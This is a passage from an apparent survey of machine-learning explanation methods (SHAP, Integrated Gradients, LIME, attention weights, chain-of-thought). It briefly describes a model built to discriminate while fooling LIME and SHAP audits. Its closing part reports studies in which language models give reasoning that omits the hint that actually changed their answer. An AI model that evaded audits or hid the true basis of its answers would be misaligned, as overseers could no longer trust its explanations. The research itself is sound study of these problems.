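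Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and the data has a second column with the same income in another currency. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, the two columns share the credit equally because knowing either one determines the output, even though the model never uses the second. Filling in a missing value from other records gives all the credit to the column the model uses, which seems right, but it requires running the model on applicants whose two incomes contradict each other. Nobody knows whether a model's outputs for such impossible applicants mean anything. Researchers have argued for both methods, and the choice probably has to depend on whether the user wants to know about the model or about the data.

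### Integrated Gradients

The gradient at the input, an obvious shortcut for explaining a neural network's output, fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so this method attributes none of the output to the input, even though the input produced all of it.

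Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings of all zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and collects the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the path, as α goes from 0 to 1. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives an attribution of 1. The attributions always sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, which is also 1 here. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral, far fewer than SHAP needs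 for an image with thousands of pixels.

In the logistic regression from the previous section, let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of "not" and "good", each going from 0 to 1. The sum before conversion to a probability is then −0.4x₁ + 2.2x₂ − 4.0x₁x₂. On the straight path, both strengths equal α. The gradient for "not" is −0.4 − 4.0α, which averages −2.4, and the gradient for "good" is 2.2 − 4.0α, which averages +0.2. These averages add up to −2.2, the sum for "not good". Shapley values computed from the same four sums are also −2.4 and +0.2, because both methods split the interaction term evenly between the two words.

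Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley values give each input ½. They acknowledge that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

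Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. These results strengthen the case for the straight path, but the user still has to choose where it starts.

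### Counterfactuals and surrogate models

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Methods usually generate edited versions of the input, run the model on each, and keep the one closest to the original whose score crosses a chosen threshold. For example, if a score above 0.5 counts as positive, deleting "not" from "not good" makes the prediction positive because "good" scores 0.9, while deleting "good" leaves "not", which scores only 0.4. For longer texts, methods such as Polyjuice and MiCE, which Madsen and colleagues describe, use a second model to help produce fluent edits.

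An advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone who can run the classifier can check one with a single query. But there are usually many ways to change a prediction, and the search returns whichever is closest under the chosen definition of distance. A loan applicant may be told that €5,000 more income would have been enough, but not that repaying one credit card would have worked too. The search may also return impossible changes, such as becoming younger, unless its designer excludes them.

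LIME's linear model is a local surrogate. A global surrogate imitates the black box over all its inputs. To build one, a developer runs the black box on, say, 10,000 reviews and trains a short decision tree to predict the black box's scores instead of the true ratings. The developer then reads the tree. The share of new reviews on which the tree and the black box agree measures how good the imitation is.

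A surrogate can match a model's outputs without showing how the model computes them. The decision tree in the previous section returns the same four scores as the sentiment classifier, but the classifier may compute them in an entirely different way, and the two could score "hardly good" differently. Danilevsky and colleagues raise this as a general concern about surrogates. A global surrogate also has to be small enough to read, and if a small tree could match the black box everywhere, the developer could use the tree instead.

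### What a user can change

In all these methods, the user makes choices that the finished explanation doesn't show. The simplest is the unit of input. If the user treats "not good" as one phrase instead of two words, the phrase gets the whole −0.40. The model is the same, but the explanation no longer gives "good" a separate positive score that might puzzle a reader. The table lists this and the other main settings. Each row starts from the word scores of −0.45 and +0.05 and changes one setting.

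| Setting | Change | Result for "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of input | Treat the phrase as one unit | phrase −0.40 |
| Baseline | Start from "good" instead of the empty text | "not" −0.80, "good" 0 |
| Perturbation scheme | Only remove one word at a time from the full text | "not" −0.80, "good" −0.30 |
| Neighbourhood width | Reduce LIME's σ from 10 to 1 | "not" −0.76, "good" −0.26 |
| Surrogate form | Add a term for the pair of words | "not" −0.10, "good" +0.40, pair −0.70 |
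| Number of features shown | Show one word | "not" −0.45 |
| Output explained | Use the sum before conversion to a probability | "not" −2.4, "good" +0.2 |

The unit also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation made of image patches can't show that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the tone covers the whole image.

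The choice of baseline determines what the scores explain. *The Explanation Game* (2019) suggests the empty string for sentiment classification, in which case the scores explain why "not good" got 0.1 rather than 0.5. If the baseline is "good", they explain why it got 0.1 rather than 0.9, and "not" is the only difference between the two inputs. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. A baseline can also hide features the model uses. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the model recognises penguins by their black backs.

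Perturbation schemes differ in which altered inputs they use and what they substitute for the missing parts. Removing one word at a time takes little computation, but the scores in the table add up to −1.10, far more than the −0.40 to be explained, because each word's score includes the whole interaction. Replacing a feature with unrealistic values causes a worse problem. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP create. The tools' explanations then reflect the non-discriminatory behaviour.

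The neighbourhood width is the most studied setting. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that changing it can reverse the sign of a coefficient when LIME explains models of tabular data, as it did for "good" above. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that an unlucky width can drop an important feature from the explanation by setting its coefficient to zero. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a wine classifier with a width of 0.1 and got a coefficient of zero for every feature. At that width, almost no altered copy is close enough to count, which leaves very little to fit. For this reason, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths, which give more stable explanations. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that widening an already large neighbourhood barely changes the explanation. But a wide neighbourhood makes the explanation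 less local, and locality was the reason for using LIME.

Whether an explanation can show an interaction depends on the form of the surrogate. With a term for the pair, the linear model reproduces all four scores exactly and gives "good" the +0.40 that most readers would expect. As with transparent models, the drawback is that there can be too many terms for a reader to take in. A 50-word review has 1,225 pairs. Showing fewer features makes the explanation easier to read but hides the lower-ranked ones. For "not good", a one-word explanation leaves out the only word whose score looks odd.

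Two runs of LIME on the same long review can also return different coefficients, because each run removes different random sets of words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. A larger sample reduces it but requires more runs of the model.

Each row in the table is a correct answer to a slightly different question, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which question it was. The freedom to choose settings is part of the tools' appeal, but it also lets someone try settings until the explanation looks reassuring. Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist of what a study should report, including the unit, the baseline and the random seeds. The checklist would help other researchers more than it would help a loan applicant, who is unlikely to know what a baseline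 is.

### An impossibility result

An attribution divides the score among the features, but people often read more into it. They take a positive number for income to mean that more income would help, or a zero to mean that the model ignores a feature. Such readings can be wrong. In the running example, "good" has a Shapley value of +0.05, yet deleting it from "not good" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4.

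Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of inference can fail for any attribution method with two properties:

- complete: the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline;
- linear: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets what it would get if its function were the whole model.

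SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The proof also assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input, and that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain one that behaves in any given way within that range and is made up of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, so it doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent.

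Now suppose a user wants to decide between two behaviours near the input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and may look only at the attribution. Call the user's lowest chance of being right across all models of the rising kind the specificity, and the lowest chance across all models of the falling kind the sensitivity. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

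Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. So the attribution offers no better guarantee than guessing.

To see why, suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant 0.6, while its average output over the baseline applicants is 0.5. Completeness alone then fixes the attribution for income at +0.1. But the output could either rise or fall with income around the applicant's level, as long as the outputs for much richer and much poorer applicants keep the average at 0.5. The attribution is the same in both cases, even though the applicant would have to change their income in opposite directions to raise the output. The full proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

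Bilodeau and colleagues provide fairly strong evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models that training would rarely produce. For a simple family of one-variable models, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they show that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. However, the networks were small, and the image tests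 covered single pixels, which few users would ask about.

Despite the theorem, attributions still correctly divide the gap between an output and its baseline, and for a linear model they also correctly show how changing the input would change the output. For very small changes, the plain gradient is reliable. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether a model reacts to a 10-pixel watermark, and assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change. About 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method won't work for a whole image, but for a question like the loan applicant's about income it takes little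 compute and is hard to improve on.

Later papers sometimes misreport the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) summarises it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the theorem is about what follows from having them. The paper's own result concerns retraining. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, a model can rely on either, and the random seed may determine which. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can then reflect each model accurately, stay the same across retrained models and put every feature in order all at once. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1%, but it leaves interchangeable features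 tied.

How much this variation between training seeds matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a bank uses one model to refuse a loan, the applicant needs that model's reasons, even if another seed would have produced different ones. But anyone who uses a SHAP ranking to argue that income matters more than debt in general should first retrain the model a few times with different seeds.

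## Local and global explanations

An applicant who asks why a bank refused her a loan wants a local explanation, which explains a single prediction. Someone who claims that the bank's model relies more on income than on debt needs a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves over all inputs. This difference in scope is independent of whether the explanation comes from the model itself or from a later step.

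Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define the two scopes formally for one type of explanation, a set of features that is enough to settle a yes-or-no prediction. A set S explains the prediction for an input x if the prediction stays the same whenever the features in S keep their values:

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z

Here x_S is the part of the input inside S, and z supplies arbitrary values for the rest. S is a global explanation if this condition also holds for every x.

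Suppose the sentiment classifier labels a text positive when its score is above 0.5. Then "not" alone is a local explanation for the label of "not good", because a text with "not" is negative with or without "good". A local explanation for the label of "good" needs both the presence of "good" and the absence of "not". A global explanation has to work for all four combinations of the two words, so it must include both words.

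### Four combinations

Danilevsky and colleagues cross the two distinctions, which gives four categories:

| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Making the prediction also yields its explanation. Example: the phrase that a rationale model keeps from a beer review | An extra step explains one prediction. Example: LIME applied to one product review |
| **Global** | The model is its own explanation. Example: a short decision tree | An extra step explains the model's overall behaviour. Example: a short tree that imitates a neural network |

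In the beer review from Lei and colleagues, the phrase about a ruby red-amber color explains the five stars for look. The reviewer also gave four stars for smell, but the phrase doesn't explain that rating, let alone how the model would rate another beer.

*LimeOut* (Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli, 2020) applies LIME to an Amazon review in which a customer calls a product great and easy to set up but complains about the missing instructions. The paper's classifier gives the review a 0.68 probability of being positive. LIME's coefficients show which words pushed this prediction towards positive or negative, but the same word could get a different coefficient in another review.

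A classifier in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) is an example of a global self-explaining model. It labels a review positive if the review contains both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good". Written as a decision tree, it requires at most four checks, and anyone who has read the tree knows what it will return for every possible review.

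The global post-hoc example is a surrogate, a small tree that imitates a neural network. If the tree agrees with the network on 92% of new reviews, it describes the network's general behaviour fairly well but mispredicts the network's output on the other 8%.

The same tree could even be self-explaining if it makes the predictions and post-hoc if it imitates another model that makes them. Post-hoc explanations can also be given for models that are not black boxes. The classifier behind the Amazon review was naive Bayes, which combines a fixed weight of evidence from each word, and Leiter and colleagues count it among the models that people can read. Bhargava and colleagues could have looked up the weights. The categories therefore apply to explanations, and one model can have explanations in several of them.

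### One model, both scopes

A transparent model provides both kinds of explanation. Leiter and colleagues point out that a decision tree is its own global explanation, and an input's path through the tree is the local one. Suppose the four-word tree tests for "very" first, and the review is "not bad but very slow". The review contains "very", doesn't contain "good", and contains "not" and then "bad", so its path ends at "positive".

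This path is accurate but longer than it needs to be, since "not" and "bad" are enough to make any review positive under this rule. According to *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), trees without redundant questions are extremely unlikely in practice. Shortening the path can be hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of features for one prediction of a tree is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large tree. Finding the smallest set for the whole tree is fast, so a narrower scope doesn't always mean less computation. For linear models, the local set is easy to find and the global set is hard.

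Paths also stop being useful when a model combines many trees. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model of mortality risk on US health survey data. The model has 6,765 trees, each up to four questions deep, so listing one person's path through every tree could take about 27,000 answers.

An opaque rationale model gives only local explanations. Leiter and colleagues conclude that such models need a post-hoc method for global explanations. One obvious method is to run the model on thousands of reviews and count how often it keeps each word. Like many global methods, this combines many local explanations into a global one, which always loses some information.

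### When averages mislead

Suppose a classifier scores 100 reviews, 50 of films and 50 of cars, and an attribution method measures the effect of each word in each review. Every review contains "nice" and "unpredictable", and being unpredictable is good for a film's plot but bad for a car's steering. Two of the car reviews also contain "recalled".

| Word | Film reviews | Car reviews | Average | Average ignoring signs |
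|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unpredictable" | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "nice" | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| "recalled" | 0 | −0.80 in two, 0 in the others | −0.016 | 0.016 |

The plain average suggests that the classifier ignores "unpredictable", although the word changes every score by 0.30. Researchers call this aggregation bias. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, illustrate it with a formula in which one feature has a slope of −5 for half of the data and +5 for the other half, depending on the sign of a second feature, so the average slope is zero. They recommend reporting the spread of the individual effects next to the average. Here the standard deviation is 5, which shows that the individual effects are large even though they average to zero.

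People who average SHAP values usually drop the signs first, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes. This puts "unpredictable" at the top of the ranking, but the ranking no longer shows whether a word helps or hurts. "Recalled" still comes last, even though it probably decided the outcome for both reviews that contain it. Lundberg and colleagues object that a single average mixes up how large an effect is with how common it is, and they prefer a plot with one dot per person. In their mortality data on 14,407 people, the plot shows that features with low average importance, including many medical test results, can have very large effects for a few people.

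A model can depend on a feature even when that feature's average is exactly zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features whose output clearly depends on the first, although the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. SHAP also evaluates the function on artificial combinations of feature values, and they chose the outputs for those combinations so that everything cancels. They needed an optimisation program to find this example, so it is weak evidence about how often ordinary models behave this way. They propose a precaution that takes almost no extra work, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The average then covers the artificial combinations too, and they prove that a feature with a small average is safe to discard.

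Local SHAP values have the reverse problem, because they pick up the model's behaviour elsewhere. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, prove this for models that apply different linear formulas to different regions of the data. Suppose a lender's model scores employees only by income and self-employed applicants only by turnover, and half of all applicants are self-employed. One employee has a side business. Its turnover would earn her 0.4 more than the average turnover does if she were self-employed, but as things are it can't affect her score. If the features are independent, her SHAP value for turnover is still

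½ × ½ × 0.4 = +0.1

Turnover comes before employment status in half of the orders that SHAP averages over, when the calculation still gives her a 50% chance of being self-employed. The +0.1 is a correct part of the comparison between her and an average applicant, but she would probably take it as a reason for her own score. Amoukou and Brunel show that LIME can also credit features that have no effect on the case being explained.

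### Explanations of a subgroup

Averaging the film and car reviews separately would have given +0.30 and −0.30 for "unpredictable", so the effects would not have cancelled out. An explanation of a subgroup falls between the local and global scopes, and researchers often call it regional. *fmeffects* (2023) defines the three scopes by whether they cover a single observation, a region or the whole input space. *VINE* (2019) treats regional explanations as exceptions to the model's general behaviour. The subgroup can also be a set of mistakes, such as all the negative reviews that a classifier labelled positive.

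Useful groups are rarely as obvious as films and cars. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) use an algorithm to choose them. One version first varies a single feature of each record while keeping the others fixed, which gives a curve of predictions for each record. The average of these curves is a partial dependence plot, a popular global explanation. The algorithm then splits the data with yes-or-no questions, as a decision tree does, choosing those that make the curves within each group most alike.

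For a model of hourly bike rentals, a single split between working days and other days removed 88% of the variation in effects that came from interactions between features. On working days, rentals peak at rush hour and fall in the middle of the day. On other days the pattern is roughly the opposite, so the average curve fits neither type of day.

Herbinger and colleagues also studied predictions of reoffending for 3,373 defendants. They trained their model on risk categories assigned by COMPAS, a commercial tool, so the findings may not hold for COMPAS itself. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American defendants than for white ones. The algorithm then split the defendants by age, at about 32, and by number of prior crimes. Ethnicity made little difference to the predictions for older defendants with few prior crimes or younger ones with many. It made a larger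 difference in the other two groups, where an auditor who saw only the average would have underestimated its effect.

More groups produce more graphs, and with hundreds of features nobody will look at them all. The software package *Effector* (2024) measures how much the effects for individual records differ from each average curve, and splits a feature only where that seems worthwhile. Amoukou and Brunel instead group records for which similar features matter, and use each group's global scores as the local explanation of its members. Their method trains new models, each without one feature, so the scores measure how much a feature helps to predict the outcome, which may differ from how an existing model used it.

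### Who needs which scope

Patients and refused applicants need local explanations, because general facts about a model may not apply to them. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 increased the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones, so an average curve would be misleading for both. Calderon and Reichart add that physicians need local explanations because they treat one patient at a time. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) advises people who run AI projects to think "local-first".

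Scientists usually want to find general patterns. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the equations of an epidemic model as an example of a global explanation, because a researcher can change the infection rate and work out what would follow. It says global explanations are often impossible for complex black boxes, while local ones are still somewhat feasible. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), most discoveries rest on global interpretations, though local ones are becoming more important for finding subgroups.

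People who approve a model also need a global explanation, since their decision covers thousands of future cases they will never see. Calderon and Reichart say the same of business decision-makers. But the reoffending example suggests that an approver should also ask for results by subgroup, especially when checking for discrimination. If the model is a black box, any global explanation will be a surrogate or a summary. The approver should ask how often a surrogate disagrees with the model, or how much the individual effects behind a summary vary.

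Developers need both local and global explanations. A local explanation can show why one strange case went wrong, but *VINE* points out that nobody could realistically debug a model by reading LIME explanations for 10 records out of 100,000. Lundberg and colleagues found a good way to combine the two. They trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures take, then swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the later data. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error. When they divided each prediction's error among the features and plotted one room's share over time, the start of the problem was easy to see. Using the same kind of plot, they also found a real fault, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

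## Disputed cases: attention weights and explanations written by the model

Experts disagree about whether two kinds of explanation are self-explaining or post-hoc. The first is attention weights, the numbers inside many neural networks that set how heavily the network draws on each part of the input. Danilevsky and colleagues count them as self-explaining, but Calderon and Reichart put them among post-hoc attributions, next to LIME and SHAP. The second is chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a large language model writes before it answers. Calderon and Reichart call it intrinsic, their word for self-explaining, while *Position* lists it among post-hoc techniques. Both kinds are common enough that reclassifying them changes which category seems to dominate the literature.

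Calderon and Reichart call an explanation intrinsic if the model generates it during the prediction and relies on it. An explanation can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, SelfExplain generates its phrase scores during the prediction but doesn't rely on them.

A good way to examine the disputed cases is to test whether the prediction depends on its explanation, by changing the explanation, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the prediction changes. A concept bottleneck passes this test, while SelfExplain and LIME fail.

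Testing whether a prediction depends on its explanation doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. A prediction can depend on a misleading explanation, for example if a rationale model kept a comma from the input as its code for "negative". An explanation can also be faithful without affecting the prediction, just as a weather report can be accurate without affecting the weather.

### How attention enters a prediction

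In the text classifiers at the centre of the attention debate, an encoder turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer gives each vector a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The last layer then computes the prediction from the weighted average of the vectors:

p = σ(α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ)

Here α is a word's attention weight, and s is the score the last layer would give that word's vector alone. People usually see the weights as a heatmap, with the most heavily weighted words in the darkest colour.

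Attention weights are part of the calculation, so there is a good case for calling them self-explaining. But how much they matter depends on what the encoder has put into the vectors. For example, if a classifier gives "not" a weight of 0.8 and "good" a weight of 0.2, swapping the two weights might barely change the output if both vectors contain similar information.

| What the vectors contain | Original weights | Swapped weights |
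|---|---|---|
| Each contains its own word: s = −3.3 for "not", +2.2 for "good" | sum −2.2, probability 0.10 | sum +1.1, probability 0.75 |
| Both contain the whole phrase: s = −2.2 for each | sum −2.2, probability 0.10 | sum −2.2, probability 0.10 |

The two classifiers produce identical heatmaps, although the first depends heavily on its attention weights and the second does not. The second classifier's encoder has already combined the two words and stored the result in both vectors, so any attention weights give the same prediction.

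### The experiments of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether real models behave more like the first classifier or the second. Most of their models used a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions and can mix information from all the words. If attention weights were a faithful explanation, they expected the weights to agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights to give different predictions.

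For the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler encoder that handles each word separately. The gap was wider on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, at roughly 0.1 against 0.65. They didn't treat gradients as the truth, and they acknowledged that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower τ. But gradients agreed with the effect of deleting each word much better than attention did, so this noise alone probably doesn't explain the low figures.

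For the second expectation, they kept the vectors fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times per text. One negative film review had a score of 0.01, with most of the attention on "waste". Shuffling typically changed the score by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the score by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead. Such sets existed for a large share of the texts. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling often changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

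These results show that once the encoder has produced its vectors, many predictions barely depend on how the attention weights are distributed over them. They don't show that the vectors are unimportant or that attention never matters.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed vectors instead of shuffling weights. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. Removing the most heavily weighted vector usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but the class stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. This was surprising for models that typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences, although a question about sport may contain several sentences that each identify the topic.

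They then removed vectors one after another until the class changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the vectors with the highest weights first should change the class after few removals. Ranking by gradient often took fewer. In all 16 models with an encoder that mixes words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the two-row example above and suggests that mixing in the encoder is a large part of why attention ranks importance poorly.

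Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention weights identify the important vectors, which is an easier test than whether they identify the important words. When a vector contains information from the whole text, highlighting the word at its position is misleading even if the weight correctly reflects the vector's importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to how Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights. A model computes its weights with a component trained together with the other layers, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights and chose new ones for each text separately. No single trained model had produced all the alternative weights. An average film review has 179 words, so it is unsurprising that some other combination of weights gives the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without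 being the only one.

They first retrained the models with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01. Attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it, so they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. It was surprisingly stable on short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

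Next they trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention as far from the original's as possible. This adversary worked, though less dramatically than the search for each text. With one setting on film reviews, its predictions differed from the original's by about 0.02 on average, and its attention differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69.

Finally, they tested whether the weights contain useful information about words. They trained a simple network that looks at each word separately, gave it fixed attention weights from various sources, and measured its F1:

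| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights helped on all four datasets. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both film review datasets, so attention weights learned in ordinary training apparently carry some information about which words matter.

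The attention weights could help the simple network even if the model that supplied them had reached its own predictions in another way, so this result doesn't show that the original prediction depended on the highly weighted words. The adversary also proves less than it seems to, because it is a different model, and two models can reach the same prediction in different ways while each one's weights accurately describe its own process. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should make people cautious about looking for one true, faithful explanation in attention weights, but that earlier work hadn't shown attention to be useless.

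### What later work concluded about attention

Modern transformers have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights called heads, so no single heatmap is the obvious one to show any longer. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out exact formulas for the explanations of a small, single-layer transformer-like classifier and concluded that LIME and gradient-based methods capture more than attention weights do.

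One reason is that a word's contribution in the formula for p is αs, not α. In the first classifier above, "not" contributes 0.8 × −3.3 = −2.64 and "good" contributes 0.2 × 2.2 = +0.44. Attention weights leave out s, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. In a review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an illustration, every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient method marked it as negative. Attention was the only method that ranked "popular" first.

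*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied how a language model responds to instructions that begin with "Do not" and name a word to avoid. Among the prompts where the model was most inclined to use the word, attention was almost the same whether or not the model obeyed. "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention in both cases, and the forbidden word received 1.1% when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. These averages can't explain why the model obeyed only some of the time, although averaging over attention heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

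The usefulness of attention also seems to vary by task. According to Lopardo and colleagues, a 2022 review of the debate by Bibal and colleagues found that it depends heavily on the task, and other work has found attention fairly reliable for grammar. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat attention as a partial signal that can suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by disabling heads. When Michel and colleagues disabled heads in a language model with 144 of them, they found that most contributed very little and that the heads with the highest average weights weren't always the most important.

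Kadem and Zheng classify attention heatmaps as post-hoc because the maps record a correlation and don't test a cause. This seems the better choice, even though the weights are part of the prediction. A weight accurately describes how the model combined its vectors at one step of the computation. Colouring a word by its weight makes a claim about the input, and that claim is an interpretation added afterwards. It may be true, but it needs the same checks as a LIME score.

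### Explanations before, during and after the answer

Language models write text piece by piece, and each new piece can depend on the prompt and everything written so far. The order in which a model writes its answer and explanation therefore partly determines what the answer can depend on. Suppose a model has to classify the review "not good" and explain its classification.

| When it explains | What the answer can draw on | Can the answer depend on the explanation? |
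|---|---|---|
| Before, and a separate step answers from the explanation alone | The explanation | It has to |
| During, by reasoning first and then answering | The review and the reasoning | Yes, but it need not |
| After the answer | The review | No |

Rationale models belong in the first row and chain-of-thought in the second. The third row covers explanations that a user requests after getting an answer. For example, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said that it had carried the 1.

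Calderon and Reichart treat all three as intrinsic. By their own definition, the third shouldn't qualify, because a model can't rely on text it hasn't written yet. It is a post-hoc explanation from the same model.

*Position* calls chain-of-thought post-hoc for a different reason. It uses the strict definition of self-explaining, which requires a model's logic to be explicit by design and small enough for people to follow. No large language model meets that standard, so any explanation of one counts as post-hoc. Under the weak definition, chain-of-thought counts as self-explaining because the model produces it on the way to the answer, so the two papers could agree on every fact about chain-of-thought and still classify it differently.

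### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers often test written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that could sway the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. The remark evidently changed the answer, so reasoning that argues for C on the merits and never mentions the professor leaves out the deciding factor. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues found that models rationalised biased answers in this way.

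In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a hint test of this kind on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the cases where one had influenced it. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8% for a model of the same name. The paper gives three likely reasons for the difference. Its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the language model it used as a judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment.

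Both figures for DeepSeek-R1 therefore depend on what the judge counts as disclosing the influence. The rate will be higher if the judge accepts "the prompt suggests C" than if the reasoning must state that the model followed the suggestion. But even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the influenced answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the influence.

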